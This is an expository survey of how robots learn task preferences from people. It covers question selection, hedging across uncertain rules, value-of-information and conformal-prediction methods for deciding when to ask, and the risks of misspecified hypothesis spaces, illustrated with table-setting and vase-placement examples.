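
A robot that starts from demonstrations can be misled by their flaws. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and keeps the mug away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot may conclude that the distance to the person doesn't matter, and then spend its first questions correcting that mistake.

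Before the robot asks anything, their method divides the task's features into three groups: those the teacher controlled well, those the teacher neglected, and those that are irrelevant. It judges which features belong in the first two groups by how they vary in the demonstrations, and it uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-controlled features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about those. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

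In simulation, the corrected starting point improved the robot's performance by 13.0% on average after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations that drew attention to it helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks, under four conditions. The corrected starting point and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and combining them worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although some participants disliked having to ignore the other features. The study tested the questions more than the diagnosis. A computer generated the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and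 gave the program the correct division of features. If the program wrongly classified a feature as neglected, it would discard what the robot had correctly learned about that feature.

### Imagining a better scene

Many programs choose comparisons from a pool prepared in advance, as in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. If the cup is in cell 5 in every picture in the pool, no choice of pictures can distinguish rule A from rule B. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot design the scene as well as the two options.

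The program samples reward functions from the posterior, keeps a varied selection, and works out the best behaviour for each. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of behaviours. An outer search changes the scene and repeats the calculation, using the results so far to decide which scene to try next. For the vase, the program would work out what the robot should do if A were true and if B were true, then look for a cup position that makes the two behaviours easy to tell apart. This resembles Brown and colleagues' search for a configuration, except that CRED maximises information instead of risk and doesn't require anyone to move a real cup.

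One of the test tasks was to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards passed 0.95 within ten comparisons. Removing either the varied reward functions or the scene design made the results worse.

Twenty-five people also tried the system, with six comparisons per task. The table shows the median correlation with the true reward.

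| How the program chose comparisons | Coffee task | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random movements in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

In the coffee task, the difference between CRED and random scenes was not statistically significant. Participants rated CRED's comparisons as easier than those of either alternative, and reported less mental effort. The researchers had given them the preference to apply, so the study measures how well participants could convey a known rule.

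### Several answers from one pair

Two options are hard to compare when each is better in some ways, for example if one robot sets the table faster and the other puts the plates down more gently. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to judge each quality separately. In some tasks, the annotators name the qualities themselves. For table setting, the researchers chose five in advance: the placement of the large plate, the small plate, the cup and the cutlery, and the formality of the setting. The most formal setting had the small plate to the left of the large one.

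A reward model learns to score a video of the robot on each quality. The robot's policy then learns from all the videos, good and bad, labelled with their scores. To get a well-set table, the user asks the policy for behaviour with high scores. In another task, the user could make the robot choose a different bowl by changing the requested scores, without retraining the policy.

The table task used 100 demonstrations, 270 of the robot's own attempts and 325 compared pairs, which gave 1,625 judgements.

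| Training | Score on the table task |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.68 |
| 325 pairs, one overall judgement each | 0.64 |
| 1,625 pairs, one overall judgement each | 0.77 |
| 325 pairs, five judgements each | 0.94 |

For the same number of judgements, asking about separate qualities worked better than asking for an overall verdict. It was also faster, because annotators watched each pair of videos only once. They gave labels about 1.85 times as fast, so 325 pairs with five judgements each take about as long as 880 pairs with one.

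Torne and colleagues don't choose pairs of videos by how informative the comparison would be, and they describe such selection as complementary to their work. Their program also discards the label when an annotator says that two videos are equal on some quality, so it loses evidence that a person has no preference.

### What each question costs the person

| Study | What the robot received | Who provided it |
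|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | One placement, and one more for each query | A computer |
| Shah and colleagues | 2 demonstrations and 3 judgements | Each of 27 people |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons | Each of 15 people |
| Merker and colleagues | Simulated demonstrations, then 10 comparisons per task | Comparisons from each of 12 people |
| Tung and colleagues | 6 comparisons per task | Each of 25 people |
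| Torne and colleagues | 100 demonstrations and 325 pairs with 5 judgements each | Demonstrators and annotators, in total |

These numbers are for different learning problems. In the coffee task, Tung and colleagues' program had to learn four weights for features it already had. Torne and colleagues' robot also had to learn the movements from camera images.

In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration and 15 comparisons taught a robot about as much as five demonstrations, so roughly four comparisons replaced each extra demonstration. The 15 people in their study preferred the system with comparisons and thought its robot did the task better. But they didn't find it easier to use, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to produce each question, which adds up to more than 11 minutes of waiting for 15 questions.

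Comparisons mainly save physical effort. On a scale from 0 to 100, Merker and colleagues' participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8, while a separate group rated the physical demand of guiding a robot arm by hand at 31.7. Without physical demand, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Judgements are also easy to give, but the robot has to do something that may be wrong. A mistake is harmless if the robot lays a spoon too early, but not if it swings a knife towards someone. Merker and colleagues showed their comparisons in simulation because carrying out arbitrary movements on a real robot would have been unsafe.

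For the vase, the three kinds of question are almost equally informative after the first demonstration. With the cup in cell 10, asking the person to place the vase yields 0.89 bits on average, and asking them to choose between a picture with the vase in cell 6 and one with it in cell 11 yields 0.87. Asking whether cell 6 is acceptable yields 0.91, if the person answers as reliably as in the comparison. Choosing between pictures is the least work, since nobody has to move anything. But if the person wants the vase in cell 3, they can show this only when asked to place it.

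## Deciding whether to act, hedge or ask

After a robot finishes asking questions, its posterior usually still includes several rules. It can act on the most probable one, ask the person again, or hedge by setting the table in a way that satisfies several of the likely rules at once. Hedging takes none of the person's time, so the robot should work out how well hedging would work before it asks again.

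### Four ways to follow an uncertain rule

A robot's attempt at setting the table either satisfies a given specification or breaks it. If the robot has many specifications, each with its own probability, it is less obvious what counts as doing the task correctly. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, Shah and colleagues propose four criteria. Under all of them, an attempt scores +1 for a rule it satisfies and −1 for a rule it breaks, but the criteria weight the rules differently:

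- Most likely: only the most probable rule counts.
- Maximum coverage: every candidate rule counts equally, however improbable it is.
- Minimum regret: every rule counts in proportion to its probability.
- Chance-constrained: someone chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The robot keeps the most probable rules until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, weights those by probability and ignores the rest.

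The "minimum regret" criterion scores an attempt as the probability that it is acceptable minus the probability that it isn't. The name is confusing, because the score doesn't measure how much value the robot loses. A robot that maximises the score makes a violation as unlikely as possible, but treats all violations as equally bad.

The example with a fork, a bowl and a plate shows how the criteria differ. The looser specification (probability 0.7) forbids the fork and requires the bowl. The stricter one (probability 0.3) also requires the plate to be placed first.

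| What the robot does | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the plate, then the bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Places only the bowl | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Places the fork | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Placing only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under minimum regret, so the robot places the plate first. Under the most-likely criterion, it has no reason to do so and would break the stricter rule whenever it happened to leave the plate out. Setting δ to 0.3 has the same effect as the most-likely criterion here, because satisfying the looser rule alone reaches the required 0.7.

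Any attempt that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one, but the reverse is not true, because placing only the bowl satisfies the looser rule and breaks the stricter one. Shah and colleagues state this implication backwards when they present the example in their paper on interactive training.

Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret for rules inferred from demonstrations. Maximum coverage is suited to cases where the rules come from several experts and the aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. The other two criteria save computation when a few rules have most of the probability.

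### Turning many rules into one plan

Whether a robot satisfies a rule about order depends on what it has already done, so Shah and colleagues add to the state a record of what each rule still requires. At the start, the stricter rule requires the plate and then the bowl. Once the plate is down, it requires only the bowl. If the bowl goes down first, the rule is permanently broken.

The robot keeps such a record for every candidate rule. In the worst case, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rules, but many combinations can't occur. In the example, the stricter rule has four possible records and the looser one has three, which would make twelve combinations, but only five are reachable. For instance, the robot can't satisfy the stricter rule while breaking the looser one.

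With these records in the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard reinforcement learning can solve. A placement has the same physical effect whatever the rules still require, so Shah and colleagues use each simulated placement to update the program's estimates for every combination of records. This made learning faster and the results more consistent between training runs.

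### Hedging at the dinner table

For a realistic test, Shah and colleagues used a posterior inferred from 30 of the dinner-table demonstrations, because it was the most uncertain one available. It contained 25 candidate rules, and the true rule was only the fourth most probable.

The researchers trained four policies, two for the chance-constrained criterion with different values of δ and one for each of the other two criteria. A robot arm set the table 20 times with each policy, and a simulator ran each policy 20,000 times. In the results table, "states" means the number of reachable combinations of records.

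| Criterion | Rules used | States | Violations on the robot (of 20) | Violations in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable rule lacked one of the true ordering constraints among the plates and the bowl. A robot that follows this rule treats either order as acceptable, so it gets the order wrong about half the time. Hedging removed nearly all of these mistakes. The few that remained may come from the small amount of randomness in how the policies choose each placement.

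The row for δ = 0.3 is the most surprising. The robot kept only the three most probable rules, which didn't include the true rule, and still made only 13 mistakes in 20,000 attempts. Hedging can evidently work without the true rule, as long as the rules the robot keeps, taken together, require everything the true rule requires.

Planning by minimum regret also helps to explain why none of the robots taught by 27 people made a mistake in the final test, although some had ranked a wrong specification first. In that study too, the robot planned this way when no one was there to judge it.

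One drawback of hedging is that it takes more computation. To plan with all 25 rules, the program had to combine 3,025 states with the 256 possible arrangements of eight pieces, which gives 774,400 states. With only the most probable rule, there would be 49,408.

The minimum-regret robot also varied its placement order less than it could have. Eight pieces can go down in 6,720 valid orders if the dinner plate, small plate and bowl must be placed in that sequence. A robot that picked among these at random would show about 6,400 of them in 20,000 attempts, but the minimum-regret robot showed only 1,962, because it also obeyed constraints that appear only in the false candidates. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and creativity. The most-likely policy used 10,215 different orders, more than any other policy, but at least 3,495 of them were invalid.

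Being able to place the pieces in different orders helped the robot when something hid one of them from the camera. It placed the others first and then waited for the hidden one to reappear. A robot that follows many unnecessary constraints has fewer ways to work around such a problem.

### When the rules conflict

Hedging requires one course of action that suits several rules. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, a simulated agent moves between the corners of a small map. Two possible rules, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, require it to visit different corners, and both forbid a third corner. The remaining rule, with a probability of 0.8, requires it to visit that third corner.

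The agent can satisfy either the first two rules together or the third one alone. Under maximum coverage, it satisfies the first two because that satisfies more rules, and it is wrong 80% of the time. Under minimum regret, it satisfies the third and is wrong 20% of the time, which is the lowest error rate any plan can achieve.

The robot can face the same problem with the vase. After the first demonstration, rules A (centre) and B (right of the cup) each have a probability of 0.476, and rule C (anywhere) has 0.048. If the cup is in cell 5, the robot can satisfy all three rules by putting the vase in cell 6. If the cup is in cell 8, A requires cell 6 and B requires cell 9. Either cell then has a 0.524 probability of being correct, only slightly better than even, and scores 0.05 under minimum regret.

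Placing the vase in cell 7 as a compromise doesn't help, because it would satisfy rule C but not A or B, for a score of −0.90. The compromise looks slightly better when error is measured in cells. The average error is 1.43 cells whether the vase goes in cell 6, 7 or 9, but cell 7 lowers the largest possible error from three cells to two.

A score close to zero suggests that the robot should talk to the person, but the planner returns the best plan it can find, whether that plan scores 0.99 or 0.05. To decide when to ask, the robot also needs estimates of how serious a mistake would be and how much a question would inconvenience the person.

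### The value of a question

Decision theorists have a standard way to compare these costs, called the value of information. The robot works out its expected loss if it acts now, then its average expected loss if it first hears the answer to a question. The difference is what the answer is worth:

net value of a question = (expected loss if the robot acts now) − (average expected loss after the answer) − (cost of asking).

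The robot asks the question with the highest net value, if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

Suppose that misplacing a vase counts as a loss of 10, asking a question counts as a loss of 1, and the robot learns for certain from the answer which cells are acceptable. The expected loss from placing the vase after the answer is then zero, so the robot should ask whenever its expected loss from acting now is more than 1.

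| What the robot has seen | Cup tonight | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss from acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in 5, vase in 6 | 8 | 10 | 4.76 | Ask |
| The same, twice | 8 | 10 | 4.97 | Ask |
| Cup in 5, then in 8; vase in 6 both times | 8 | 10 | 0.11 | Act |
| Cup in 5, then in 8; vase in 6 both times | 8 | 1,000 | 10.9 | Ask |
| Cup in 5, vase in 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Act |

The robot has the same posterior in the third and fourth rows but makes opposite choices, because the vase in the fourth row is an heirloom. A robot with a fixed confidence threshold would make the same choice in both rows. With a threshold of 95%, for example, it would act in both, because it is 98.9% sure that cell 6 is acceptable. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to confidence thresholds, which also need tuning for each new task.

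The first and last rows show what goes wrong when a robot asks because it is uncertain. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks whenever the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking too often. But the entropy over the three vase rules is 1.23 bits in both rows, so such a robot would treat them alike, even though no answer could change where the vase goes when the cup is in cell 5.

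The table includes only tonight's loss, but the answer to a question is also useful later if the robot will set the same table again. After the varied demonstration, the expected loss of 0.11 is too small to justify asking, which adds a loss of 1. Over ten evenings with the cup in cell 8, however, the expected loss would total 1.09, assuming that nobody corrects the robot in the meantime.

The robot may not need to ask, though, because people can correct it. If the only consequence of a mistake is that someone moves the vase, a loss of 2, the expected loss after the first demonstration is 0.95. In that case, the robot should put the vase down and see whether anyone objects.

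### Letting a language model estimate the value

A household robot can rarely list every rule and judge how bad every mistake would be. Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate the quantities in the formula above. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, proposes questions with a limited set of answers, and predicts how a user with each preference would reply. The program then applies the formula to these estimates.

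They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with several different penalties for asking a question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of the tasks involved a robot, but flight choice resembles table setting in that the program had to infer a user's preferences from five earlier choices.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to household tasks. In its text-based simulation, an assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The program, REVOIR, has a language model propose candidate preferences and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers to several questions, estimates how much each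 answer would improve the plan, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
| REVOIR, without examples of other users | 50–52% |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56–59% |

REVOIR with examples asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Without the examples, it did about as well as an assistant that asked at every opportunity, with only one eleventh as many questions. It did about six points better than that assistant when it had the examples, so the gain seems to come from knowing other people's preferences rather than from the rule for asking. Even the best version left more than 40% of the preferences unsatisfied.

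In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed the simulated user to correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method tested. The researchers also found that language models left to decide for themselves whether to ask a question did so less often when given more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve the answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

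REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The heirloom vase example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the robot shows a person pictures of the vase in cell 6 and in cell 9, and the person picks the one that fits their rule, A or B, 99% of the time. After the varied demonstration, A is 90 times as probable as B. If the person picks cell 9, the two rules become about equally probable, so the robot still can't tell which one the person holds. Looking one question ahead, the robot would value the answer at about 0.98, just under the question's cost of 1, and so would not ask.

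But the robot could ask again whenever the first answer is cell 9. If the two answers are independent, this reduces the expected loss from 10.9 to 0.31, with an average penalty of 1.03 for the questions. A robot that looks only one question ahead would overlook this option and risk the heirloom.

The REVOIR experiments used language models to simulate users. In a check on the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real users is an important next step.

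### Robots that ignore the price of asking

The value of information is useful only if the robot's estimate of its own reliability is sound. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) measured this in simulation for robots that had just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The robot could choose a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong.

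A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one added 10, and a question carried a penalty of 3. The simulated person gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, since the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80% accuracy, the averages are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The two averages are equal at about 59% accuracy. This threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1. If that penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

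Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open vision-language models (7 to 16 billion parameters). The models' diagnoses from camera images were no better than always naming the most common cause, and their stated confidence was generally unrelated to whether they were right. The models did not adjust how often they asked questions when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. Whether they gave a diagnosis depended heavily on the order of the possible answers. In half of the cases Pathak and Krishna tested this way, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from at least 78% to at most 6%.

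Asking one question did help. The four models with usable results then identified the cause 70% to 81% of the time, close to the simulated person's own accuracy. Pathak and Krishna conclude that a designer should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence.

Instead of asking, the robot may also be able to get the information it needs from its own sensors. Force measurements from the wrist and gripper identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, while no image method got above 55%. Four of the six models gave better diagnoses once they received the force data as text. A robot can't sense what a person wants this way, but it can check the cup's position again before interrupting anyone.

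### Asking often enough to reach a target

Another approach sets a target success rate instead of a penalty for asking. A household might require the robot to choose correctly 85% of the time and let it ask as often as it needs to reach that rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of options with a known chance of including the right one.

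1. Collect scenarios typical of the robot's work, and have a person label the right action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each scenario, have a language model propose four actions, add "an option not listed here", and record the probability the model gives to each.
3. Score each scenario as 1 minus the probability of the right action. A high score means that the model was surprised.
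4. Sort the scores. For N scenarios and a target of 1 − ε, take the score ranked (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
5. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one option remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask the person to choose.

With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, q is the 341st smallest score. If q is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives 0.55 to putting the vase in the centre and 0.35 to putting it by the cup, both options remain and the robot asks. If the model gives 0.90 to the centre, only that option remains and the robot acts.

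The method works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and the chance could be lower with an unlucky set. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets.

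The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate, but if they are poor, the sets become larger and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues found this when they replaced their usual language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

KnowNo was tested on two real robots. One sorted toy food for a simulated person whose preferences it only partly knew. The other carried out ambiguous requests in an office kitchen, such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one.

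| | Sorting food | Kitchen requests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Attempts in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |
| Correct plans without any help | 41% | 62% |

The plans met the targets, but the robot had to ask many questions, especially when the task depended on a person's tastes. The simpler method of adding up the model's probabilities until they reached a set total required even more help for the same share of correct plans. The robot asked for help in every sorting attempt and in 81% of kitchen requests.

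### What the guarantee covers

In the kitchen, the robot failed to complete some tasks it had planned correctly because its movements went wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures. It assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers faithfully.

KnowNo's guarantee also applies to scenarios on average, not to each kind of scenario, so a robot that is wrong only on the one evening in ten when the cup moves can meet the 85% target without ever asking about that evening. The guarantee also counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave the same as fetching the wrong drink, which is why Pathak and Krishna contrast it with a policy that minimises cost.

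A few demonstrations are not enough to calibrate the method. Even in its basic form, it needs at least six labelled scenarios for a target of 85% and 19 for 95%. With fewer, the rank needed in step 4 doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. Ren and colleagues took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label their 400 scenarios. A manufacturer could collect labelled scenarios from many households, but the guarantee would then hold for households on average, and it could fail every evening for someone with unusual habits.

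*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to translate a spoken or written instruction into linear temporal logic. A language model builds the formula piece by piece. When more than one piece is plausible, the program keeps only those that a second model also rates as plausible. If several remain, it asks the user for help. Adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

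The guarantee in this case is that the formula means the same as the instruction. If someone asks for a fork and a spoon without specifying an order, a correct translation won't specify one either, so the method can't recover a preference the person left out.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts how each would end, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then judges which outcomes fit the request, with "none of the above" as an extra option. After calibration with 80 scenarios and a target of 85%, the robot has three responses:

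- If one movement remains, it carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm, and learns from the correction.

The model was overconfident at first. Asked to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, it could settle on the right-hand hole because all ten movements went there. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list what the user might mean before it judges the movements, so that it considers that the user could be left-handed. The robot then asked fewer unnecessary questions and still reached its target.

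On ambiguous requests, a system that asked questions succeeded 15 percentage points more often than a similar one that never asked. When a robot that could ask questions put a cup into one of two bins, a person had to guide it for about 6% of the movement, compared with 10% when people decided for themselves when to step in. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of guidance, because answering is easier than steering the robot's arm.

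These guarantees all require that the calibration scenarios resemble the ones the robot later meets. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that robots often violate this condition, and *INSIGHT* (2025) notes that the guarantee formally holds only when the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution. A household breaks the condition when it buys new plates or has guests.

Situations missing from calibration can do more damage than changes in how often familiar ones occur. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system meant to miss no more than about 5% of failures, in a room where the robot could start in the upper or lower half. When a quarter or half of the calibration runs began in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if such starts later became much more common. When none did, the miss rate rose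 sharply. Calibration scenarios in which the cup never leaves cell 5 would have the same gap.

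## How a confident inference can be wrong

A posterior over rules has a similar gap when the person's rule is missing from the hypothesis space. Suppose the person in the vase example wants the vase three cells to the right of a candle. The candle was in cell 3 in both varied demonstrations, so the person put the vase in cell 6 each time, with the cup first in cell 5 and then in cell 8. The robot considers only rules A (centre), B (right of the cup) and C (anywhere), so it gives rule A a probability of 0.979, with a 95% value-at-risk of 0.

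The next evening, the candle is in cell 6. The robot has no rule about candles, so it puts the vase on top of the candle, although the vase now belongs in cell 9. A collision check would only shift the vase to cell 5 or 7, which are also wrong.

The robot calculated its bound correctly, but the calculation assumes that the person's rule is A, B or C, and it is none of these. With the candle in cell 6, the normalised regret is 0.85, far above a threshold of 0.3, yet the robot would announce that it had seen enough demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues count such an announcement as a false positive.

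More demonstrations make this worse if the candle stays where it is. A third one, with the cup somewhere new and the vase in cell 6 again, raises the robot's confidence in the centre rule to 0.999. Choosing queries by risk doesn't help, because moving the candle doesn't change what any of the three rules predicts, so the robot has no reason to move it. A robot that asks about random configurations might move it by chance.

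If the candle rule had been a fourth candidate with an equal prior, it and the centre rule would each have had a probability of 0.495 after the two demonstrations. With the candle in cell 6, the 95% value-at-risk would then have been three cells, and the robot would have asked. Even a prior of 2% for the candle rule would have been enough to make the robot ask.

Rules about order have the same weakness. Shah and colleagues' posterior covers only formulas that fit their template and use propositions defined in advance. If a person wants the bread on the table only after the guests sit down, the robot can't infer that rule unless someone has told it how to recognise a seated guest.

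### When no rule fits

One sign of a missing rule is that none of the robot's candidates explains what the person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this as a test. Most robots that use the softmax model have a fixed β, the number that represents confidence in the demonstrator. The paper's robot infers β together with the reward weights, whose overall size is fixed so that values of β are comparable. If β is low for every set of weights, the person's behaviour looks random whichever reward the robot assumes. The robot can then ask for clarification, ignore the input, or fall back on its prior.

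In an experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could consider three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the robot's features, β was correctly low for every set of weights.

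The researchers then repeated the second task with the person in a different starting position but kept the start and end of the robot's path the same. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a short route regardless of the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low after their demonstrations. Its confidence was also low with all 12 demonstrations, although the laptop still ranked slightly ahead.

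The candle is like the paths that happened to avoid the laptop. The centre rule gives each of the two placements a probability of 0.90, so a careful person who wants the vase in the centre is 98 times as likely to make both placements as someone who chooses cells at random. A robot that inferred β would therefore become more confident in its rules. The poor fit appears only after the candle moves, and by then the robot may already have put the vase on the candle.

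Corrections may not reveal the problem. Suppose the candle is in a new place on each of the next three evenings, and each time the person moves the vase to a cell that fits neither the centre rule nor the cup rule. If the robot treats these corrections as ordinary demonstrations, its posterior changes as follows.

| Corrections | A: centre | B: right of the cup | C: anywhere | 95% value-at-risk with the vase in cell 6 |
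|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.979 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.006 | 0.455 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.884 | 0 |

After three corrections, the robot has concluded that the person doesn't mind where the vase goes. It keeps putting the vase in cell 6, which suits both rule A and rule C, and its bound is still 0. Rule C and β = 0 both make every cell equally likely, so the placements can't show whether the person is indifferent or has a rule that the robot can't represent. The fact that the person moved the vase at all can show this, because someone who didn't mind would have left it alone. To use that evidence, the robot needs to model when people make corrections as well as where they put things.

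A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, either. In another test by Bobu and colleagues, participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but the feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the tabletop and then ran along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural. The robot treated a single demonstration as noisy and needed all 12 to identify the right weights clearly.

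The researchers also tested a version for people who correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The robot compares the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed its known features by the same amount. The more the push exceeds that minimum, the lower the robot's estimate of β and the less it learns from the push. In a study with 12 participants, this method reduced regret when people corrected something outside the robot's features, such as the tilt of the cup, and made no significant difference when the robot had the right feature. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour. They didn't rate it as significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense because ignoring a push about tilt doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

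A larger hypothesis space only partly solves the problem. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more rules a robot can consider, the more likely it is that one of them will fit any given input, so a missing rule looks like slight noise. The robot may need a lot of varied input to detect that no single rule fits all of it. Adding features for the candle, the salt and the window therefore makes a missing rule less likely but harder to notice.

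The diagnosis by Merker and colleagues can find features that a teacher neglected, but only from a given list of candidates. In both of their simulated tasks, the list contained all four features that mattered, along with four distractors. Their method improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% under those conditions. Even if the candle were on the list, a language model could mark it as irrelevant, which would pull that feature's weight towards zero. The pull is stronger the higher the probability the model assigns to the feature being irrelevant, so a less confident mistake would be easier to overcome.

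### Telling preferences from mistakes

The robot can also have the right features and the wrong model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and bad habits. Someone who puts the vase in cell 6 every evening could be any of these people:

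| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| The vase in the centre | Does what they want |
| The vase anywhere except the centre | Always does the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Puts the vase in cell 6 regardless |

All three descriptions fit perfectly and will continue to, however long the robot watches. Varied environments can reduce the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, but they don't help here, because the person who always does the opposite will do so in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If the robot rules out no planners, any policy it chooses will have at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the evidence.

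Preferring the simplest explanation does little to help the robot choose between the first two people in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts turns the first person into the second, so the two descriptions are almost equally simple, even though they imply opposite actions for the robot.

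The third description may even be simpler than an accurate one. It needs only a record of what the person does, while an accurate description must also specify the person's biases, which can be intricate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, based on arguments of this kind, that a reasonable description is more complex than the degenerate ones.

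They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no observation can supply. One example is the softmax model, under which people choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes a person who does the opposite. It also excludes a person who puts the vase in cell 6 purely out of habit, since under the model someone with no preference chooses at random. The second exclusion is riskier because participants' tendency to lay the fork before the spoon suggests that such people exist.

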